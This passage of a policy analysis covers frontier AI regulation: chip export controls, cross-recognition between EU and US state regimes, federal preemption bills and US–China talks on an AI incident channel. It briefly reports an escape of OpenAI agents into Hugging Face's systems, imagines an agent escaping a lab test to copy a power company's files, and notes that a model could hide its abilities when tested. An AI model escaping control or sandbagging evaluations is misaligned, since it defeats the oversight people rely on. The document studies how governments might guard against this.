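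According to a BIS (2026) press release, the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions on American technology. It does nothing directly for safety. The licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a Chinese lab needs a licence however thoroughly it tests its models.

### Chips as a lever over training

Moonshot's cancelled deal supports the broader argument that whoever controls the chips can control frontier training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Nvidia provides over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A government that can influence these few companies could make safety testing a condition of supplying chips.

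The United States has already used its control over chip supply to change a foreign company's behaviour. In 2024 it made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, G42 would otherwise have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and $1.5 billion from Microsoft. The EU has no such control and has to rely on the value of its market. Only one or two governments can therefore apply this kind of pressure, and other countries may see that as a reason to build their own chips.

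The United States also has limited influence as a chip supplier if China would rather do without its chips. Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, but Chinese customs first refused to admit them, and Beijing then told companies to favour local hardware. The Online Citizen reports that, by March, American officials said no H200s had been sold.

Chinese chips are not yet much of a substitute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that all chipmakers sell each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei could make many more chips even as its share fell.

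Better training methods are a more serious problem for the argument. If the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, which 4,000 B200s could perform in 36 days. Control over chips would then delay the spread of the ability by a few years but not prevent it. A delay is still useful if defenders prepare in the meantime, but this control works best on the newest and most expensive models.

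Chinese developers already build strong models with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but they also rented a good deal more abroad, and Kratsios alleges that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could still build such models if the new rule really cut them off.

A frontier training run can be spread over several sites, each working alone for, say, 500 steps before exchanging results. If a step takes 10 seconds and the exchange takes 16, the sites exchange results about once every 83 minutes, which hardly slows the run. Spreading the work this way makes a run harder to spot for anyone looking for one enormous building, and it could defeat a licence that applied only to large data centres. It doesn't reduce the number of chips the run needs, however, so a government that tracks chip sales and rentals would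 lose less visibility than one that watches buildings. Records of those sales and rentals could also help governments verify an agreement on training.

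## Recognising one regime's compliance in another

A developer that sells in several markets has to satisfy several governments, wherever it keeps its chips. Much of what they require overlaps, and a government can reduce the repetition by accepting work the developer has already done for another. Each of the three American state laws has a clause that allows this, but only for compliance with federal rules. No provision in force treats compliance with the rules of the EU, China or an American state as compliance with the rules of either of the others.

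### Four ways to avoid doing the work twice

**Equivalence** means that one government treats compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. EU data protection law works this way when the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send Europeans' data there without extra safeguards, as they have been able to do with Japan since 2019. The EU's Court of Justice can overturn these findings. It struck down two covering the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. A third has applied since 2023.

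**Mutual recognition** is narrower. Each government keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests, inspections or auditors. American and European inspectors used to visit the same medicine factories to check much the same things. Under an agreement updated in 2017, each side can rely on the other's inspections. The American regulator, the FDA, first assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, and did not accept them all for human medicines until July 2019.

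**Common technical standards** specify how to make or measure something without changing the law. Shipping containers have standard dimensions and corner fittings, so a crane in Rotterdam can lift a box packed in Shanghai even though the two ports apply different customs rules. An AI equivalent would be an agreed method of measuring how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, though each government could still set its own limit on that help.

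**Preemption** works only within one country, where a higher level of government displaces the rules of a lower one. The higher level can set a minimum, like the federal minimum wage, which California exceeds. It can also set a single standard, as in the federal law that bars states from regulating airline fares. SB 53 preempts the rules that California's cities and counties have adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

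### What the state clauses accept

California's equivalence clause covers only the reporting of safety incidents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. As long as the developer follows that standard, California treats the state reporting duty as met, even if the developer reports only to the federal government.

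A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal standard also violates California law. Because the office may designate guidance, the clause could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against developers that make the declaration. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

The developer's other duties, including its safety framework, still apply. The office can designate only federal documents, so it cannot designate the EU's Code of Practice, however strict it is.

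New York's clause is almost the same, but a developer that relies on it must send the state a copy of every federal incident report, according to IRMI, an insurance research institute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls this "federal reciprocity". The term overstates the arrangement, since nothing obliges the federal government to accept New York's reports in return.

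Illinois recognises federal compliance more broadly than California and New York do, but on stricter conditions. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly deems a developer compliant with the whole act to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard. That standard must match the state's on mitigating catastrophic risk and require independent audits. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers the clause broader than those of California and New York, which only let their agencies designate a federal standard, whereas the Illinois agency "shall" designate at least one. Congress has passed no frontier statute, so the agency has no federal audit requirement to designate.

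Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets the signed version of the clause as excusing only the duties that correspond to federal ones. If that is right, a developer would probably still have to file its ownership statement in Illinois.

A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would recognise commitments to follow EU requirements. It would shield developers from liability for certain disasters, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon, if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, and follow the protocol. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice, or by signing a testing agreement with a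 federal agency.

That wording is too loose. The clause requires the developer to agree to be bound by the European requirements, but it doesn't explicitly require the developer to have followed them.

### Europe's own route, and China's lack of one

The Code of Practice covers compliance with the AI Act, not with any foreign law. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard for these models, though signing is not conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign could submit the framework it wrote for California as evidence, but the AI Office would judge it against the AI Act. California doesn't approve frameworks, so the company would have no state approval to cite in support.

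Article 39 of the AI Act allows assessment bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk systems before sale. An American laboratory might one day certify AI in a medical device this way. The article does not help developers of frontier models, because those models need no such certificate.

EU legislators could write a similar article for auditors of frontier models, but there are few auditors to recognise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, and that the government should do the checking until one develops.

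China's Interim Measures have no clause accepting a foreign safety assessment. Of the four devices, common technical standards have the best chance of including China, because no government would have to declare another's law adequate. The institutions already exist, since TC260, which wrote Framework 3.0, is a standards committee, and China takes part in international standards work on AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. This requirement is weak because a company can describe how it uses a standard without meeting all of it. But developers could add a shared test for dangerous abilities to these frameworks without any change in the law.

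### The federal bills

The main proposals in the United States would displace overlapping state laws. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (Biometric Update, *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

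The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

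According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who helped write the draft, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) limits preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Its preemption section has no expiry date.

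That section forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. The sponsors evidently meant it to cover the three existing state laws, since the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three as examples of its targets, but a court might read "new" as excluding them. States would keep their generally applicable laws, so a public nuisance suit like California's against OpenAI could probably go ahead.

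A single national standard need not be a weak one. In several respects the July text is stricter than the state laws it would displace:

- A loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems, which fits California's definition poorly, would be much easier to cover.
- The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks are adequate, not just whether they followed them, as in Illinois.
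- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The danger is that states could no longer fix gaps in the bill's coverage. The July text would require a framework only from large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. California now requires a framework from a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI development over three years. The July text would not, and on the sponsors' reading it would stop California from doing so. The official in charge could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so covering this company again would take an act of Congress.

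Revisions to the FRONTIER Act dated 19 November would leave stronger state rules in force, making the bill a minimum standard. California could then still require a framework from that company, and developers would still face several sets of rules.

The Senate is working on its own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators wanted to give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

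Anthropic has also circulated a draft, which The Next Web reported in October would override some state laws. The company called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline, and its effect on the states will depend on statutory wording that has yet to be added.

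| Proposal | Effect on state frontier rules | Single standard or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Displaces rules on developing models for three years | Single standard, temporarily |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bars new obligations in three areas | Single standard in those areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November revisions | Keep stronger state rules | Minimum |
| Senate draft, as of September | Overrides state AI laws | Single standard |
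| Anthropic's draft, as leaked | Overrides some state laws | Single standard where it applies |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Depends on the eventual text | Not settled |

None of these proposals would change a developer's obligations under EU law. Even if the US adopted a single standard, a company that sells in Europe would still have to comply with two regimes.

### One framework for Brussels, Sacramento and Albany

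A large American lab may want a single framework to satisfy the EU, California and New York when New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists risk assessments, governance frameworks, model cards and incident reports among the duties common to these regimes, so the lab can use much of the same text for all three.

| Part of the framework | What can serve all three | What the lab must add |
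|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and safeguards | Tiers for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, with a response to each | Brussels: manipulation, criteria for acceptable risk and a forecast of when models will pass the next tier |
| Security of the weights | Protection against insiders and outsiders | Little |
| Internal use | Assessment before extensive use and during it | Sacramento and Albany: regular summaries, normally every three months |
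| Outside evaluation | A description of who tests the models | Brussels: independent testing, unless an exception applies |
| Level of detail | A full account of each procedure | Albany: "in detail", so a summary that passes in Sacramento may fall short |
| Updates | A yearly review | Brussels: a log of changes; the two states: publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Disclosure | One master document | Brussels: the unredacted text; the two states: a public version that explains its redactions |

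The lab can also publish one model card for each release, because SB 53 allows the transparency report to be part of a larger document. Little separate paperwork is needed. New York requires an ownership statement, and its filings go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Incident reports are harder to combine because the deadlines differ. Suppose the lab learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that a person has died because the lab lost control of a model, and that nobody else is in danger. New York's 72 hours end on the morning of Thursday 4 March. The Code of Practice allows ten days for a death, until 11 March, and California allows 15, until 16 March. The lab would do best to use New York's deadline for every report, except where another rule sets a shorter one, such as the Code's two days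 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Now suppose Congress had set a 48-hour deadline and both states had designated the federal rule. The lab would file one report with the federal government and send New York a copy. California would need nothing more, but the AI Office would still need its own report.

Using a single document also creates a legal risk. If the lab promises the EU ten expert tests for biological risk and includes that promise in the framework it publishes for California, it could be fined up to $1 million in California for skipping one. This benefits the public because a European commitment becomes enforceable in an American court, but the lab's lawyers may see it as a reason to move the European material to a separate annex.

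None of this would be enough for a Chinese filing. To offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, the lab would still need to file its algorithm, pass a security assessment, document its training data and label the chatbot's output. Security requirements that TC260 published in 2024 called for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and what counts as acceptable depends largely on China's content rules. The lab could reuse its testing staff and some of its records on data and security, but the filing does not require its thresholds for weapons and loss of control.

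### Whether recognition rewards the weakest regime

Critics of recognition worry that companies will choose the regime that requires the least and present its approval everywhere else. A medical device manufacturer can choose a notified body anywhere in the EU, and the certificate is valid in every member state. The French company PIP had a certificate from the German body TÜV Rheinland for breast implants that it secretly filled with industrial silicone. By the time French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, women in dozens of countries had received the implants. The case shows that when many countries rely on one check, they all share its failures, but because PIP deceived its assessor, it does not prove that the company had sought a lenient one.

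The state clauses give developers little room to seek out weaker rules. Each accepts only federal standards at least roughly as strict as its own, and each state can punish a developer that breaks the federal standard it chose to follow. Their weak point is the phrase "substantially equivalent", which an agency under political pressure could interpret too loosely. SB 3444 is much more open to abuse because a developer could choose the least demanding of several routes to the same protection from liability.

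Supporters reply that companies could use the time saved for safety work. CSIS treats a lighter compliance burden as one of the aims of federal preemption. The money is trivial for large developers: if a lab spends $5 million a year on SB 53 and earns $30 billion, recognition could save it less than 0.02% of its revenue. Specialists' time matters more. If 40 people test the lab's models and spend a tenth of their time preparing separate reports, one shared report could free up to four people's work, although no state clause requires the company to use that time for testing.

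The reply is more convincing for the tests themselves. If three governments each required a trial with 100 volunteers, half of whom used the model while trying to answer questions about a pathogen, each trial would measure the model's effect with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A single trial with all 300 volunteers would reduce that to about 6. But nobody would repeat the trial independently, so a mistake in its design could mislead all three governments.

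Recognising foreign test results is safer than recognising compliance with a whole foreign regime, because a government can still apply its own limit to the results and demand another test if it has doubts. If it recognises compliance as a whole, it also accepts the foreign limit and has to rely on the foreign regulator to enforce it.

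## Coordination between governments on the most capable models

Before a government can rely on another country's safety tests, it has to talk to the people who run them. China and the United States, whose companies make the most capable models, agreed on a regular channel for such talks only in September 2026, and they have not yet settled most of the details.

The Biden administration had earlier proposed AI talks with China. A speaker on ChinaTalk recalled that Beijing at first gave the idea a "cold shoulder", partly out of anger at American export controls. It agreed once it realised that other countries were looking to the two powers for leadership and that it would give up little by talking. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic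 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. China's foreign ministry announced that they had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, as the newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. He said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

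They took about four months. In the meantime, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models, which China denied. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and then told reporters that the dialogue existed. He also said that the United States had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that could threaten national security.

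Xi's state visit to Washington later that week made both ideas official. China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same commitments but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), it said both leaders had agreed to use that term, though China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference would matter if one government meant only the most advanced models and the other all AI, but neither has defined its term.

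On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary does not list that subject. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American licence rule on rented chips took effect. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report in China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.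 Xinhua's report does not mention a session of the AI dialogue.

Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The known business is mostly trade, including a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the whole group.

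### The understanding on military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on limits for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

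Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's call for human control over AI could include them, so the Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it. In May, by contrast, China announced an AI agreement that the White House fact sheet left out. Each government seems to publicise the part of the talks it values most, so a commitment reported by only one of them is weak evidence of what both accepted.

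Bessent's two sentences also describe different rules. A rule about "any" military decision would require a person to be involved each time, while a rule about "major" actions might let a warship's guns fire at incoming missiles automatically, as some already can because a sailor would react too slowly. It is unclear whether a cyberattack by an AI agent would count as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding concerns military use of AI, so it would not change any developer's duties.

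### What the incident channel leaves open

In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not define a reportable incident, name the people who would staff the channel or explain what either side should do after an alert.

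Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a Shanghai lab on a Saturday night and starts copying files from a power company in Texas. Chinese officials would have to decide whether the theft threatened national security. If they thought it did, they would need to know which American office was on duty to take their call. After the call, the Americans might expect the lab to shut down the agent and hand over its logs, while the Chinese might think the warning was enough.

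Misunderstanding is the main danger in such a case. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help each side establish the facts early. Earlier hotlines between the two countries have been unreliable. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

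The channel also depends on companies, which are usually the first to know that a model has escaped. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, points out that the plan does not involve them. No American federal law requires developers to report such an escape to the government, and China does not require regular reports on internal models. The governments could therefore learn of an incident too late to warn each other, however quickly they answer the hotline.

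### Why no agency can speak for either side

Asia Society argues that bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power and the powerful agencies lack that skill. The table combines its account with the guide to Chinese agencies by Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*

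| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for extreme dangers | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and other institutes |
| Requiring tests before release | No agency | The internet regulator, mainly for content |
| Judging cyber threats | National Security Agency and two civilian cyber offices | Ministries of state security and public security |
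| Coordinating AI policy | Several White House offices | The economic planning agency, informally |
| Leading the talks | Treasury | Probably He Lifeng's officials or the foreign ministry |

CAISI knows the most about testing but cannot stop a release, and it has little political protection. Asia Society reports that the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. That month's executive order gave security agencies the lead in setting a classified benchmark for hacking ability. Treasury has the president's confidence but few staff who work on AI.

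China's internet regulator has the authority that CAISI lacks. Sheehan considers the regulator the best counterpart for talks on testing, though it has little recent experience working with foreign officials. He finds the same difficulty across the Chinese system, where officials used to dealing with Americans often have little power at home.

The choice of delegates will affect what the talks can achieve. Diplomats and security council staff led the 2024 meeting in Geneva, and Asia Society blames their lack of technical knowledge and authority for the channel's collapse. But the change of president might have ended the channel anyway, since ChinaTalk's speaker describes Trump's early approach as dismissive of AI safety.

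### Europe, the network of institutes and the UN

The EU is not part of the US–China dialogue and works with other governments on testing mainly through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists the EU AI Office among the members, along with institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries. China is not on that list, which Belfield drew up shortly before the network first met in November 2024.

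China wanted to join, and according to Sheehan, foreign contacts told Chinese experts that the country would need its own safety institute even to be considered. Some of those experts then pressed the government to create one. The result, after months of argument between ministries, was CnAISDA, an association of existing institutes. It has not led to close contact with Washington. Asia Society found in mid-2026 that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

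Unlike most members, the AI Office has a legal right to demand access to a model. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, so the Office could in principle tell a partner government what it learned from testing a model. Developers would probably object.

China and the EU's member states are all members of the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules or address military uses.

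The United States opposes global governance of AI, as Kratsios has told the UN. China prefers the UN and bodies it leads, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. The EU can help set standards in the network and the UN, but it has no direct influence over the only channel in which Washington and Beijing discuss incidents.

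### Warning each other of incidents

Incident warnings are the least demanding of four forms of cooperation the governments could attempt. Sun argues that they require only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

A duty to warn foreign governments when harm crosses a border would narrow one opening for regulatory arbitrage. A developer can avoid China's rules on public services, and possibly the AI Act, by keeping a model inside the company. The duty to warn would apply whether or not the developer had released the model, so the developer could no longer count on keeping its failures from foreign governments, though the model would be no safer.

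Nuclear safety provides a good precedent. Two days after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union admitted the accident that evening. Within five months, governments had agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others of the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident if significant radiation may cross its border. An AI agreement could similarly define an incident by its possible effects abroad, which would avoid a dispute over what counts as superintelligence.

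An alert could give only the time, the systems at risk and the network addresses the agent was using, and leave out how the developer trained the model. Even so, it would reveal that the developer had an unreleased model capable of the attack, and it might reveal an undisclosed software flaw that the sender's own spies were using.

Victims would detect some cheating, as the Swedes did, because an agent leaves traces in the systems it enters. But attackers can hide behind servers in other countries, and an escape that the developer contains leaves no trace abroad. A government could also blame deliberate spying on a runaway agent, and it would have strong reasons to withhold the logs needed to check that claim.

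### Sharing test methods

Experts in both China and the United States favour exchanges about testing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" but recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Sheehan also leans towards exchanges on that subject, and Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive information.

A model can pass a safety test when it has ten minutes and no tools, but fail when it has a day and a web browser. If testers in both countries used the same time limits, tools and number of attempts, it would be harder for a developer to present a pass on an easy test in one country as proof of safety in the other.

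Test questions are more sensitive than test methods. People can learn something dangerous from good questions about pathogens, and a developer that obtains the questions can train its model to pass. Governments could therefore share the design of a test and keep their questions secret. Access to models is harder to agree on. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful assessment, while officials in Washington may suspect them of wanting it to acquire American technology.

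Models with downloadable weights avoid that problem because both governments can test the same copy. Suppose each runs the same 200 hacking tasks, and one reports a 30% success rate while the other reports 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. One team probably ran the tests differently or misreported its results, and the two could repeat the tests together. These checks would not reveal whether a government had withheld its best tests.

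Nuclear and biological risks may be a better first subject for talks between the United States and China than hacking. Neither country wants AI to help terrorists build such weapons, and the US Energy Department's nuclear agency and laboratories have run classified tests on Anthropic's models since April 2024. Hacking is harder to discuss because each government accuses the other of doing it.

### Common thresholds

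Two governments could go further and agree on a test result that would require a developer to add safeguards or delay a release. Experts have agreed on red lines that identify which dangers matter, but governments would have to agree on numerical thresholds.

A common capability threshold would close the most important loophole for downloadable models. If one country restricts models that complete 20% of the tasks in a hacking test and another waits until 40%, a developer whose model completes 30% can publish its weights in the second country, and people in the first can download them. The most permissive threshold therefore effectively applies to downloadable models everywhere. A common capability threshold would also cover distilled models, which compute thresholds can miss.

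To prove that a model is below the limit, a developer has to reveal roughly how capable it is. The limit may also be secret. The American benchmark under the June order is classified because publishing it could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence.

Either government could test a released model to detect whether its developer had breached the threshold. It could not test an unreleased model, and a model that recognised a test might hide its abilities. Even if the presidents agreed on a threshold, neither could enforce it through a frontier safety law, as the EU could.

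### Verified limits on training

The most demanding agreement would cap training or forbid certain training runs, and inspectors would verify compliance. Belfield describes how governments could build up to this. At first, developers would notify their own government before a large run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval. Data centres would report how customers used their chips. An international agency would check that each country enforced its rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips.

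Such a system would block several ways of evading the limit. Moving a training run abroad would not help if the host country had to enforce the same limit. Keeping the model internal would not help either. Splitting a run between two companies would fail if inspectors counted their chips together.

Inspection would also expose the most information. Inspectors might learn where a country keeps its computing power, which customers use it and how much of it serves the armed forces. Belfield cites a proposal to reduce this exposure by sending random chips a cryptographic challenge. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about the work itself.

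Random inspection could be effective even if inspectors check only a small share of chips. If a registry listed one million chips, a government could secretly move 36,000 of them, enough for a frontier training run. If inspectors then asked to see 100 registered chips chosen at random, the chance that all of them were in place would be 0.964¹⁰⁰, or about 2.6%, so the inspectors would catch the government more than 97% of the time.

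That calculation works only for registered chips. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for China could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than five days, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each. A registry would have to start with a search for these chips, which their owners have good reason to hide.

Belfield bases his case for this system on the small number of suppliers. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than for any of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. He acknowledges that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the case, and that building these institutions could take decades. Chinese support is another problem. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept "being folded passively" into a compliance system that America had defined alone.

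### Should rivals talk, or regulate at home first?

Supporters of talks argue that rivals can cooperate on dangers they share. Kelly's *Ahead of Beijing*, written for the American Institute for Security and Technology, calls cooperation on such risks a strategic choice rather than a concession. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee explains why China might agree. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, Beijing began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking models while Chinese networks stayed exposed to them. That gives it a practical reason to want rules on misuse and escalation, even as it promotes AI agents at home.

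Sceptics think talks help whichever country is behind. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Fudan University, Anthropic warned in May that Chinese labs could narrow the gap to a few months through rented chips and distillation. Some Chinese commentators instead accuse Washington of seeking talks because it fears losing its lead.

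The sceptics' argument is strong against limits on training. Suppose the leader's largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the follower's uses 10²⁶, and both grow 4.6-fold a year. A cap of 10²⁷ would stop the leader after about five months and the follower after 18, so the follower would have about 13 months to catch up. The argument is much weaker against incident warnings, because the follower would learn almost nothing from them about building a better model. Test methods fall in between, because a developer can use a good test to find where its model needs work.

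Sheehan, who supports dialogue, believes the most important steps for now are the ones each country takes at home. He expects at most light coordination, not promises that depend on each other. Gaps in domestic law support his view, since a government can't warn of incidents it never hears about or enforce a threshold its laws don't contain.

But domestic rules need not always come first. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push both governments to build the institutions they lack. International meetings can have this effect. China created CnAISDA partly to qualify for one, though the pressure did not produce a new agency with the power to test models.
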